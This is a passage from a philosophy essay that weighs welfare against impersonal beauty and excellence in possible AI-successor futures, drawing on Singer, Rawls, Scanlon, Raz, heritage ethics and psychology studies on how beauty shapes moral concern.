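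These thresholds depend on the stipulated scores. If the machines of the empty future scored 60 or less for excellence, their future would never beat ours, whatever the value of k. But it would be strange if the only objection to replacing everyone with unconscious machines were that the machines might not be accomplished enough.

Another option is to count excellence only where someone is conscious. The empty future then loses its 90 points, so its value is 0 and the human future beats it for every k. People can set k at 5, or at 500, without preferring a world in which nobody feels anything. But they then have to agree with Sidgwick that beauty and knowledge have no value apart from consciousness, and so give up Moore's claim about the beautiful world that nobody sees. They can still deny that only happiness is ultimately good, because two equally happy futures can differ in V.

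If we count only the excellence that somebody appreciates, the successor future's lead shrinks too. If its AIs appreciate half of what their civilisation produces, its excellence counts as 45, and k must be above 400/44, or about 9.1, for it to beat the uniform future. If they appreciate only a tenth, k must be above 50. On this view, if a civilisation produces theorems faster than anyone can read them, the unread ones add nothing to its excellence.

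The last option is to deny that k exists, because welfare and excellence are incommensurable. One future can still be better than another if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. The successor future is better than the human and empty futures by that test, but the other four comparisons have no answer.

Joseph Raz gives a test for telling incommensurable options from equal ones in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If two options were exactly equal, slightly improving one would make it better than the other. But someone who can't choose between the uniform and successor futures will probably be just as torn if we add one point of welfare to the uniform future.

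Complete incommensurability is hard to believe, though. Ruth Chang points out that Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a hopeless painter. If the painter improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd if one of those steps made comparison impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Similarly, almost anyone who cares about excellence at all would think a future with 601 points of welfare and 1 of excellence seems clearly worse than the successor future.

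As in Parfit's case of the doctor and the two writers, we could also end up with a worse future even if no single exchange is for the worse. We might swap the successor future for the uniform one, and then swap the uniform one for a future with 590 points of welfare and 80 of excellence, which has less of both than the successor future.

### Could enough beauty make up for any amount of suffering?

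The formula has a more serious problem if excellence can grow without limit. Imagine a future with so much suffering that W is −1,000,000. If k is 5, more than 200,000 points of excellence would make that future good overall. A smaller k only raises the amount required. If k is 0.001, it takes more than a billion points. A civilisation that filled billions of galaxies with art and science might reach any figure we name.

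Counting excellence only where someone is conscious doesn't solve this problem, because those who suffer may not be those who enjoy the art. John Rawls mentions the claim that the achievements of the ancient Greeks justified slavery. Anyone who uses the formula has to accept that claim if the achievements were great enough.

Total utilitarians face a similar problem, since on their view enough mild pleasure can outweigh any agony. But that pleasure at least benefits other individuals, while impersonal value could outweigh the agony without benefiting anyone.

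One reply is to cap how much excellence can count, for example by replacing kE with 900 × E/(E + 90). This term is 450 when E is 90 and approaches 900 as E grows, without ever reaching it. The successor future is then worth 1,050, the uniform future about 1,010, the human future 460 and the empty future 450. The successor future now ranks above the uniform one and the human future above the empty one, and no value of k could do both. The cap also means that no amount of excellence could make up for a W below −900.

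The drawback is that excellence hardly matters once there is plenty of it. A civilisation with an E of 9,000 gets about 891 points for it, and would still get about 818 if it lost nine-tenths of its art and knowledge. The value of our excellence would also depend heavily on how much existed elsewhere. The 60 points of excellence in the human future are worth 360 if we are alone, but if aliens somewhere had already reached 9,000, ours would add less than a tenth of a point. And if welfare has no ceiling, it outweighs excellence as futures get larger. If both futures were a hundred times as big, the uniform one would lead the successor one by 40,000 points of welfare, and excellence could make up at most 900 of them.

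Another reply is to give priority to suffering. On the strict version, no amount of excellence can make up for any suffering. But then a single headache would outweigh all of science, and the empty future, whose machines feel nothing, would be better than any realistic human one. Counting suffering ten times over instead doesn't help, because ten times as much beauty would still outweigh it.

A more moderate version gives this priority only to extreme suffering. Pains differ by small degrees, so there seems to be some point at which a slightly worse pain becomes one that no amount of art could make up for. Any large future also carries some risk of extreme suffering, and if even the smallest such risk took priority, we could never accept any risk for the sake of excellence. I still think a vague boundary is easier to accept than the claim that enough sculpture could justify torture, but it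 leaves open how to treat small risks.

### A museum wing or a thousand people's sight

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer discussed a real choice between art and welfare in a *New York Times* article of August 2013. He explained it further in a talk soon afterwards, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development*. A large firm that advises donors had said on its website that there was obviously no objective answer to which cause to support. Singer used the choice between funding a new art museum wing and preventing trachoma to show that some cases do have an objective answer.

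Trachoma is an infection that slowly dims people's sight and can leave them blind for ten to fifteen years. Singer assumes that preventing one case of blindness costs $100, which he says is more than most studies suggest. The same $100 given to the museum might improve the visits of 100 people. He asks whether you would go to see the new wing if one visitor in every hundred went blind for 15 years. He wouldn't go at those odds or at one in 1,000, and thinks he would seriously consider it only when the odds got into the millions.

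If he refuses to visit at a one in 1,000 risk of blindness, he must think that preventing a case of blindness is worth more than 1,000 improved visits. The money that prevents one case would provide only 100 improved visits at the museum. This fits the article's conclusion that the charity offers "at least 10 times the value", which Createquity's *Uncomfortable Thoughts* (2013) quotes. If he would go only at a risk of one in a million, the charity offers 10,000 times the value.

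People in the arts were appalled. The AAMD, an association of museum directors, published a letter from Yale arguing that cultural institutions would perish without large gifts, and that much of what makes life worthwhile would perish with them. That might be a good reason not to let every museum close, but Singer was comparing the trachoma charity with one more wing, and losing a wing is much less serious than losing all museums.

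Singer's reasoning implies that giving $100,000 to a museum amounts to letting 1,000 people go blind. Financial Advisor's *Harvard University Deserves Ballmer's Millions* objects that he takes the existence of a cure for granted, and that a civilisation that discovers cures can't be so single-minded. This may be right about universities, and Singer could agree wherever there was evidence for it. It is harder to see how a museum wing would lead to another cure.

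Everyone in this dispute is arguing about what art does for people. Singer's lottery measures what a visit is worth to the visitor, so it leaves out any other value the paintings might have. To test for impersonal value, we should imagine that $100 could either prevent a case of blindness or stop damp from destroying a great mural in a sealed cave that nobody will ever enter. Nearly everyone would choose to save the person's sight. We could then ask how many such murals it would take to change their minds. People who say no number would be enough are treating unseen beauty as worthless, or at best as a tie-breaker.

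Knowing which use of money does more good also doesn't establish what an institution should do. In *The logic of effective altruism*, Singer says that the money two New York museums were spending on extensions would have done more good restoring people's sight. But he doesn't suggest that the museums should have spent it that way, since they had a different purpose and their donors might have sued.

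### Risking lives for heritage in war

Giving to a museum means failing to help some people, but protecting a building in a war may put people in danger. In 2012, a group linked to al-Qaeda destroyed ancient tombs in Timbuktu, which led to the International Criminal Court's first prosecution of heritage destruction as a war crime. ISIS later attacked Palmyra and other ancient sites, and some called for military force to protect such places.

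Protecting heritage in war can conflict with protecting people. Suppose an army can drive the enemy out of a town either by shelling a temple or by fighting from house to house. If it spares the temple, more soldiers and perhaps more civilians will die. Supporters of intervention to protect heritage often deny that there is a conflict. Matthes (2018), in *Saving Lives or Saving Stones*, examines their claim that protecting people and protecting heritage are two sides of the same coin.

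Frowe and Matravers (2024), in *Stones and lives*, argue that heritage is not morally special but one of many goods that help people's lives go well, so we have to balance it against the others, including life itself. Heritage may still justify some risk. Trebuchet's *Should we risk lives to save cultural heritage* reports a 2018 lecture in which Matravers described the view that no artefact is comparable to the loss of a single human life. Taken literally, that view would stop us repairing cathedral roofs, because roofers sometimes fall.

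Roofers agree to do the work, and Helen Frowe and Derek Matravers think risking your own life is very different from risking someone else's. In *Intentionally Killing for the Sake of Heritage*, a chapter of their 2019 Getty paper, they discuss the Monuments Men, who risked their lives to recover stolen art during the Second World War. The men's courage may have been admirable, but it didn't give them permission to kill anyone for the art.

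The chapter also describes a man called Colin, whose boss is about to dismiss him unfairly. Losing his job will cause him great distress and financial hardship, but he may not attack her even if there is no other way to keep it. Frowe and Matravers say this is because a job is the wrong type of good to defend by violence, not simply because the harm to Colin is too small. The same may be true of a statue. If so, however high someone set k, it would mean only that the result was better, and they would still have no right to hurt people for excellence.

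A harder case is a person who methodically destroys every work in a gallery. Killing her might be permissible if nothing else would stop her. But it might also be permissible to kill someone who was destroying every car she came across, so we could explain both cases by our interest in law and order, without appealing to the value of the art.

Whether bystanders may be asked to give something up depends on whether they have to accept the value in question. Frowe and Matravers argue in Getty's *Proving Too Much* that we may sometimes put a bystander at risk to save other people from worse harm, whether or not she agrees that their lives are valuable. They call human life "impersonally valuable" for this reason, meaning that everyone has to accept its value, not that it is good for nobody. They think heritage plausibly gets its value from what it contributes to the lives of a particular group,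 so it is much less clear that an outsider has to bear a risk for it.

Someone who believes in impersonal value could reply that everyone has obligations to a beautiful temple too. But an obligation to admire it, or to spend some effort and money on it, is much weaker than an obligation to risk one's safety for it. In *Risking Civilian Lives to Avoid Harm to Cultural Heritage*, William Bülow argues that exposing civilians to serious danger without their consent is a wrong that we can justify only to avoid a greater evil, and that damage to heritage is rarely a greater evil.

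Local people might consent to the added danger. If the residents of a city would rather face it than lose their old centre, a commander who protects the centre is respecting their wishes. But residents seldom all agree, and small children cannot consent.

### Who may impose an ideal on other people?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism judges acts by the principles that people could reasonably reject, and it explains why it matters that somebody has to give something up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that the grounds for rejecting a principle have to be personal, such as the burdens it would put on someone, and that impersonal values alone are not enough to reject it.

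Scanlon accepts that there are impersonal values. He thinks the Grand Canyon's value may itself give us reason not to flood it. But nobody can demand this of us on the canyon's behalf as part of what people owe each other. Its value counts indirectly, because people have good reason to want to live in a way that respects valuable things. Someone could therefore reject a principle that stopped her from looking after the canyon when doing so would put little burden on others.

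Suppose a government wants to halve everyone's income to build a magnificent structure in deep space that nobody will ever see. Its citizens have a strong personal objection to becoming poorer. Nobody has a comparable objection to leaving the structure unbuilt, except perhaps a few people who have devoted their lives to it. On Scanlon's view, the government would therefore wrong its citizens by building it.

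Parfit argues in *On What Matters* (2011) that Scanlon should drop the restriction to personal reasons. He discusses policies that affect who will be born. If we use up the Earth's resources, the people who live in two hundred years may have much worse lives than the different people who would otherwise have existed. Parfit thinks the worse outcome should count as a reason to reject a principle that allows such policies, even though it would be worse for nobody in particular.

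Parfit's example is a serious problem for Scanlon, but it is about welfare. It shows that we need the impartial perspective, not that we should also count beauty that benefits no one. Even someone who counts beauty has to weigh it against the complaints of people who would lose their income.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues against imposing ideals of excellence through politics. He discusses perfectionism, which here means the view that society should promote excellence. A strict perfectionist thinks society should aim only at excellence, and so would rank the successor and empty futures tied for first. A moderate perfectionist weighs excellence against other values, much as the formula does.

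Rawls rejects both as principles of justice. He asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or their own ideals. He thinks they wouldn't accept a standard of excellence, because they might lose some of their freedom for the sake of someone else's ideal. So a government may not tax people to support opera merely because opera is intrinsically valuable, if the people who pay get nothing in return. People can still pay for it voluntarily, and Rawls also allows public funding when nearly everyone agrees on how to share the cost.

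Rawls later relaxed this. *Political Liberalism* (1993) applies his strictest limits only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and lists wilderness areas and museum funding among the questions that usually fall outside those limits. A vote to protect a forest for its beauty may then be acceptable. But a decision to replace the human future with another one would determine whether anyone had rights at all, so it is hard to see how it could be exempt.

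Raz defends a gentler kind of perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom*. He argues that governments should help people lead good lives and may judge which ways of living are worthwhile. He thinks choosing freely has value only when we choose something good, and that many good options depend on a shared culture. For example, nobody can be an opera singer in a society without opera. A government can subsidise theatres and honour artists without punishing people who don't go to the theatre.

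Subsidies come from taxes, which people have to pay whether or not they like opera. Raz can reply that people who don't like opera still benefit from living in a society with a wide range of good options. This reply works only if the excellence benefits people. Raz says that the goodness of anything ultimately depends on what it contributes, or could contribute, to human life. He and Rawls disagree about subsidizing opera, but neither gives a government any reason to make people worse off for beauty that nobody could enjoy.

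### Trading instead of imposing

People with different ideals might be able to trade with each other instead. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how well this could work in a civilisation with advanced AI. They doubt that everyone will come to share the right values, so they think trade is a more likely way to reach a very good future.

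Trade works best when people want different things. Suppose hedonists own 90 galaxies, including a particularly beautiful one, and nature lovers own 10. If the nature lovers care only about preserving the beautiful galaxy, they can exchange all 10 of theirs for it. The hedonists then have 99 galaxies for hedonium instead of 90, and the nature lovers have everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse say groups might also differ in how soon they want things and how they feel about risk, and they expect superintelligent AI to make such trades easier, since it could find good deals and enforce contracts.

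People can also gain by pooling resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "hybrid goods" for things that satisfy two ideals at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. The successor future could be a hybrid good. Suppose one group cares only about welfare, another cares only about excellence, and each controls half of all resources. Suppose also that a future built with half the resources gets half its score. If the first group builds the uniform future and the second builds the empty one, together they produce 500 points of welfare and 45.5 of excellence. If they pool their resources to build the successor future, they produce 600 and 90, so both groups do better.

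But this depends on the successor future being nearly as good for each group as that group's own ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it will be when both groups have linear views, because each group's ideal is then likely to be very specific. A hedonist who could turn concert halls into hedonium has little to gain by sharing them with music lovers. Ideals that are nearly the same can be just as hard to combine. Two people who each want the universe to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

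Greater wealth might make linear views more common, since people soon satisfy most of their ordinary wants and then look for other ways to spend. That could be good for beauty, though people's motives might not be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some people might want more shrines to themselves, or more galactic art installations than a rival has. Billionaires currently give away only about 6% of the $800 billion a year that their wealth might be expected to earn.

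Threats are a more serious danger than failed deals. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over his resources. She could similarly threaten someone who thinks unseen beauty matters by saying she will wreck a distant planet's rings. Carrying out that threat need not harm any conscious being, so laws that protect only people and animals wouldn't stop her.

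If people carry out threats, they could ruin an otherwise very good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views that put a ceiling on the value of good things but not on the badness of bad ones, and that add up the two separately. On such a view, devoting even a small share of resources to carrying out threats would probably make the whole future worse than nothing. They conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats, even if we have to give something up to do so. They also think we should give at least a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, which would presumably include the view of people who only want to keep the Earth as it is.

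The rules for making decisions also matter, because a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly, instead of letting the minority pay for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that if only a few people hold power, the right values are less likely to be represented among them. This matters especially for beauty that benefits nobody, because people who pursue only their own interests have no reason to protect it. If a handful of people owned every planet and none of them cared about wild ones, nobody would buy a wild planet for its beauty.

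## Are intuitions about beautiful futures reliable?

Someone who keeps a distant planet wild only because she cares about its beauty is trusting a feeling about a place she has never seen. People judge whole futures in much the same way, from a short description and the picture it brings to mind. Such a feeling can mislead the person who has it, even if there are no aesthetic facts for it to get right or wrong. She may think she is responding to how well the inhabitants live when she is responding to the scenery, or she may call a future ugly when it is only unfamiliar.

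### Beautiful animals, faces and buildings

Psychologists have tested how beauty affects moral concern for things that exist now. Klebl, Luo and Bastian (2020), in *Beyond aesthetic judgment*, report six studies with 1,662 participants in total. In the first, participants saw pictures of beautiful and ugly fish, butterflies and birds, and felt a stronger desire to protect the beautiful ones. The result was the same for faces, and for lakes, mountains and buildings, which can't feel anything.

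Someone might want to protect a lake without thinking that it matters for its own sake. Young (2021), in *We believe that beautiful animals are more deserving of our protection*, describes two follow-up studies in which the team addressed this possibility. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether harming the animal or building would be morally wrong, and beautiful animals and buildings again scored higher.

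The team thinks beauty works through a feeling that beautiful things are pure. In the first study, beauty had no direct effect on the desire to protect an animal. Participants found the beautiful animals purer, and the purer they found an animal, the more they wanted to protect it. But *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* raises the possibility that people talk about purity to justify judgements they made for other reasons. If so, the participants may have called the animals pure because they cared about them.

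The effect doesn't depend on that explanation, and other researchers have found something similar. *The Moral Significance of Aesthetics in Nature Imagery* (Kim, Cunningham and Aribarg, 2022) found that more beautiful nature photographs produced more moral concern among 775 American adults, and again among 406 others. The effect was stronger in people who said beauty was important to them.

Whether this influence is a mistake depends on what people are judging. Trusting attractive people more is an error, because a person's honesty doesn't depend on their looks. That error may be smaller than psychologists used to think. *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* found it mainly in judgements of women, and more for warmth than for moral character. But a lake's beauty may be a good reason to protect it. Hettinger, in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, argues that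 beauty is neither a trivial value nor an inappropriate basis for treating animals differently. Someone who believes in impersonal value can say that Klebl's participants saw a real reason to protect the buildings.

Of the two scores for each of the four futures, beauty may properly raise E, but it should raise W only if the inhabitants enjoy the beauty. A reader who sees a painting of gleaming towers and concludes that the people inside must be happy makes the same error as an employer who hires the better-looking candidate.

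People may make a subtler version of this error when they judge the empty future. Doran (2022), in *Aesthetic Animism*, argues that appreciating beauty puts us in a valuable state of mind but also leads us to falsely represent beautiful things as sentient. If he is right, a person who admires the empty future's machines may be partly imagining that they are sentient. This can't fully explain why beauty matters to people, since Klebl (2021) found that beauty raised the moral standing people gave animals independently of how much mind they thought the animals had.

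### The same animal in a better picture

A beautiful fish and an ugly fish differ in more than beauty. The ugly one may look more dangerous or less familiar. Two later sets of experiments avoid this problem by showing the same species looking better or worse.

Shaw, Dunn and colleagues, in *Using photo editing to understand the impact of species aesthetics*, asked people in the UK to divide an imaginary £5,000 between three animals in need of conservation. These were an animal that people generally like, one they generally dislike, and a test species, which some participants saw in an ordinary photograph and others in an edited one. According to Deakin University's *Animal beauty is in the eye of the ... Photoshop expert*, the editing made the animals fluffier, gave them bigger eyes and removed sharp teeth. The median donation was £500 lower for the unedited photographs.

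The dead leaf butterfly is brightly coloured with its wings open and looks like a withered leaf with them closed, so comparing the two appearances requires no image editing. Faunalytics' *What Can A Butterfly's Wings Reveal About Support For Conservation?* summarises three experiments that used it. In an American sample of 500, average support for protecting the butterfly on a four-point scale was 3.5 with open wings and 3.3 with closed wings. A second American experiment, with 497 people, confirmed the result, and in a Polish sample of 364 the averages were 2.7 and 2.5. These differences are small. The gap between people low and high in right-wing authoritarianism in the second American experiment was more than twice as large, at 0.5 of a point.

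Real donors may respond less to an animal's looks than people in online experiments. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* cites an analysis of a large offline fundraising campaign in which the appeal of the species had no effect on how much people gave. The methods were too different for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason to doubt that a pretty picture of an AI future would greatly change what people would pay for it.

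Even a modest preference for beauty can lead people to protect the wrong things if nothing corrects it. *Confronting species aesthetics with ecological functions in coral reef fish* found that the most attractive fish tend to be ecologically similar. A programme that saved the prettiest species could therefore fail to protect much of the variety that keeps a reef working. People who chose the most attractive parts of a future to preserve might make the same mistake, for example by keeping concert halls but not the schools that train musicians.

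### What people mind about human extinction

These experiments are about things people can see. The closest evidence on how they judge the whole human future comes from studies of extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes:

- there is no catastrophe
- a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population
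- a catastrophe kills everyone

Given only these descriptions, 83% of a British sample, 88% of an American one and 66% of a group of Oxford students ranked the first outcome as best and the last as worst. Which gap is greater depends on what someone mainly minds. People who mainly mind the deaths should say the gap between the first two outcomes, since it covers four-fifths of the deaths, while people who mainly mind the loss of the future should say the gap between the last two, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them.

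Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. The "long-term" version reminded participants that survivors could go on to have a long future. The "utopia" version added that humanity would live for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of participants who said the second gap was greater, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

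| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder alone doubled the figure in both samples of the general public, though participants could have worked out its content themselves. Many had apparently been thinking about the deaths and not about the centuries afterwards. A first reaction to a future may likewise depend mostly on which part of it the description mentions.

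Participants in the utopia version were also told that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture" would be lost forever, which the original version didn't mention. Some of them may have been responding to the culture and not the happiness. The experiment wasn't designed to separate welfare from excellence, so the utopia result isn't clear evidence that people care about the welfare of future generations.

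More recent work suggests that achievement does matter to people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in three samples from the United States and China thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Schubert and his colleagues had found 78% in an American sample. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly. That could be an impersonal reason, but people may also value progress because it makes lives better.

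The same study shows that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Coleman's team asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Similarly, people who call an ugly future the worst thing imaginable when asked about it alone might rank it quite differently when comparing it with a future full of disease.

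### Numbers too large to picture

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have pictured one oily bird and put a price on how that made them feel.

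Judgements about human lives show some of the same insensitivity. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was only 9.5%. Thinking about the city seems to have reminded them how much larger the world is.

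If participants meant to count deaths, their answers were still very high. Suppose someone would give top priority to the city only if its destruction were certain, which would mean an expected loss of a million lives. In a world of eight billion people, a one in 8,000 (0.0125%) risk of extinction has the same expected loss. The median answer of 9.5% is 760 times higher. Participants might have had other reasons, such as distrust of small probabilities, but the size of the gap suggests that eight billion deaths felt only somewhat worse to them than one million.

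The philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. This is a serious problem for people who dislike the uniform future. They may picture a single contented mind in a grey room, find it dull, and feel much the same however many minds they try to add.

It is also a problem for the halving rule, under which each further copy of a life adds half as much value as the one before. The total rises quickly at first and then barely moves, but we would expect the same pattern from someone whose imagination had run out. To check, she can ask herself whether a billion *different* happy lives seem much better than ten. If they don't, her feelings are insensitive to number, and we can't learn anything from them about copies in particular. If the different lives seem far better and the copies don't, she probably does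 object to the sameness.

### Familiarity and the reversal test

People also tend to like what they are used to. James Cutting (2003) repeatedly showed students some lesser-known Impressionist paintings over a term, and their usual preference for the better-known ones disappeared. But when Aaron Meskin and colleagues (2013) did the same with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages most critics despise, students liked them less the more they saw them. A dislike that survives long exposure therefore deserves more weight than a first impression. Nobody can get used to a future civilisation in advance, though people can listen to a lot of AI-made music before deciding what they think of a world filled with it.

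Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for attachment to the familiar in "The Reversal Test" (2006). If somebody thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask her whether decreasing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she must think the present amount is about the best possible. That would be a surprising coincidence, so she needs to explain it. If she can't, we should suspect that she prefers the present amount only because it is the present amount.

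One complaint about the successor future is that its cities would be hideously intricate. A critic who says this, but denies that our own cities would be more beautiful if they were much plainer, has to explain why human beings in the twenty-first century should have hit on the ideal amount of detail. She can reasonably answer that our builders design for human eyes and memories, which can take in only so much at once. But this explains only why intricate cities would be bad *for us to look at*. AIs that could follow a pattern across ten thousand façades might find our cities as bare as we find a multi-storey car park.

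Bostrom and Ord also consider the cost and risk of making a change. These can be good reasons not to make it, but they don't show that the result would be ugly.

A second version of the test, the double reversal test, is meant for people who still aren't sure. Suppose a pollutant is slowly wearing the detail off every building in the world, and architects add ornament to make up for it. Later the pollution ends and restorers recover the old detail, leaving cities much more intricate than before. If the critic would rather keep the new ornament than strip it off, she doesn't really think that more intricacy would be worse.

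She may reply that she objects to losing the streets she knows, not to intricacy itself. That is Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things, and he would deny that it is a bias. We can test whether it is her real reason by imagining the intricate city on a bare moon, where it replaces nothing. If she still finds it hideous, her reaction doesn't come from the loss of those streets.

The objection to uniformity does better on the reversal test. Many people who would hate to see the world reduced to one language and one cuisine would be pleased to have more of both than there are now, especially if machines could translate. So they aren't just defending the present amount of variety.

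### Elegant theories and ugly experiments

Beauty can also mislead people who never picture the future, if they choose a theory of value because it is simple and then do whatever it recommends.

Suppose we can turn each tonne of matter into one of two things. Arrangement A yields only 10.01 units of pleasure. Arrangement B yields 10 units of pleasure and 8 of knowledge. If we count only pleasure, and count each tonne separately, we will turn all the matter in the universe into A. We will give up all the knowledge for 0.1% more pleasure. If a unit of knowledge is in fact worth as much as a unit of pleasure, the universe will have 10.01 units of value per tonne instead of 18.

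An untidy theory with a long list of goods could also leave out something important. But pursuing the listed goods will usually protect the omitted one by accident, because some of them tend to occur with it. If a theory has only one good, no other goods limit the pursuit of it.

Simple rules don't always lead to monotony, though. A rule nearly as short as the first could make the value of each arrangement grow with the square root of the matter used for it. If the first tonne of A were worth 10.01 and the first tonne of B were worth 10, the best split under this rule would be almost equal, with 50.05% of the matter going to A. The monotonous result comes from assuming that the billionth copy adds as much value as the first, and people may accept that assumption partly because it makes the arithmetic simple.

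Scientists disagree about whether elegance is a sign of truth. The physicist Roger Penrose has said that an attractive idea may be more likely to be true than an ugly one. The philosopher James McAllister argues in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) that scientists come to find a kind of theory beautiful because similar theories have succeeded. If so, past success gives their taste some support, but that taste can become outdated. For example, after centuries of describing planetary motion with circles, astronomers were slow to find Kepler's ellipses attractive.

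In *The future won't be pretty*, Stuart asks whether the aesthetic value of an experiment's design is any guide to its epistemic value. A design has epistemic value, roughly, if it reliably identifies what causes what, and aesthetic value if it gives pleasure to someone who contemplates it. His main evidence comes from experiments that AI systems have designed.

One of these systems, MELVIN, works on quantum physics. It randomly combines representations of optical equipment from a "toolbox", tests whether each combination would work, and adds useful combinations to the toolbox as new tools. MELVIN found a way to produce a particular entangled state of several particles after Mario Krenn and his colleagues had tried for several weeks to find one.

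The physicist Aephraim Steinberg called the resulting experiment "gorgeous" in *Scientific American*, but he had second thoughts when Stuart asked him about this. He had mostly admired the chip that the human team built and the fact that the scheme worked at all, while the part the AI designed was probably less elegant than many human designs. His admiration for the achievement had influenced his judgment of its beauty, much as finding a face attractive can improve our opinion of the person's character.

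Steinberg also showed Stuart an example from his own laboratory, where his team had designed a clean, smooth pulse for controlling atoms. An optimisation program produced what looked like a messier version, which worked better in simulations, and the team didn't know why. Steinberg adds that people tend to find elegant solutions without help, so the problems left for AI are those with arcane solutions.

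Stuart concludes that beauty is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for a good experiment, and that making a design prettier won't generally improve it. One ugly design that works is enough to show that beauty isn't necessary. Ugly designs tend to be *better* only where people have already used up the elegant ones.

In ethics too, philosophers may have given short principles most of their attention because they enjoy finding them. If the best account of value were as irregular as Steinberg's messy pulse, we might never have found it. Frankena's long list of goods may be closer to the truth than any single principle, although some of its entries may be noise that a better theory would remove.

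But physicists can check whether the atoms end up in the right state, whereas we can test a theory of value only by seeing whether its verdicts on particular cases are believable. For the uniform future, this means relying on the same sense of bleakness whose reliability is in question.

### When ugliness is a warning

The case for trusting that sense is that any list of what people care about will have gaps, and a feeling that something is wrong may be the first sign of one. The woman offered a plastic forest could be noticing such a gap.

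Jane Jacobs gives a real example in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). The tenants of a housing project in East Harlem hated its large rectangular lawn. A social worker couldn't understand why they kept bringing it up, and when she asked, they usually said "What good is it?" Finally one tenant explained that the city had pulled down their homes and scattered their friends, and that there was nowhere nearby to get coffee or a newspaper, yet important visitors looked at the grass and thought it was wonderful.

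For a long time the tenants expressed their complaint only as dislike of the lawn. They had lost friends, shops and a say in where they lived, so their dislike was evidence of lost welfare, and anyone who dismissed it as a matter of taste would have missed that. The planners had their own aesthetic reaction, a liking for open green space, and it misled them. If our reactions to AI futures work like the tenants' reaction, a future that looks ugly may often turn out to be bad for the people in it, and a welfarist has as much reason as anyone to take those reactions seriously.

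Sometimes such a reaction doesn't reflect any hidden loss. In 1887 a group of French artists and writers, including Guy de Maupassant, protested that the Eiffel Tower would disfigure Paris. Few people today could name anything the city lost by building it.

### Changing the looks and keeping the welfare fixed

An experiment could help separate a real warning from a reaction to appearances. Participants would all read the same account of how well the inhabitants of an AI future live, covering their health, friendships, freedom and pleasure. Half would see it illustrated with handsome cities and half with ugly ones. The account would have to say how much the inhabitants enjoy their surroundings, so that their welfare is the same in both versions. Participants would then estimate how well the inhabitants' lives go and say how good the future is overall. Finally, the researchers would tell them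 that only the pictures differed and let them change their answers.

| Result when only the pictures change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Participants think the inhabitants of the handsome cities live better | Beauty has distorted their estimate of welfare |
| They rate the future higher overall, but withdraw this when they learn about the pictures | The pictures swayed them in a way they don't endorse |
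| They rate the future higher overall and stand by it | They value its beauty for its own sake |
| Both groups dislike the future equally | Something other than its looks is bothering them |

The last result would be the most interesting, because it would justify searching for what the description had left out. Researchers could keep the pictures the same and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the inhabitants chose their way of life or whether their mathematicians all prove the same theorem. If changing one of these removed the dislike, that feature would be a good candidate for the loss that nobody had put into words.

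The butterfly experiments and those of Shaw and colleagues show that the first half of this method works for animals, but they did not test it on AI futures. The extinction studies included questions about the long-term future, but they described it only in words and never varied how it looked.

Experiments on futures would face an extra difficulty, because nobody knows a civilisation of AIs the way some people know real animals. Shaw's team also ran focus groups, in which people who knew more about the species felt more empathy for the animals in the *unedited* photographs and found the edited ones uncanny. Their knowledge seems to have made them less swayed by the prettier pictures. Participants judging AI futures would lack that knowledge, so they would need much more than a paragraph and an illustration to give reliable verdicts.

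## What would change in AI priorities if these judgements counted?

Nobody has run such experiments on AI futures, but governments and companies already have to decide how fast to develop AI and which risks to reduce first. Their decisions depend partly on whose interests, and which other values, they count. A 2026 dispute shows how much this can matter. Bostrom calculated when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive. He found that they could often gain from an early launch even if it might well kill them all. Critics replied that his calculation left out most of what was at stake.

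### Bostrom's model for people now alive

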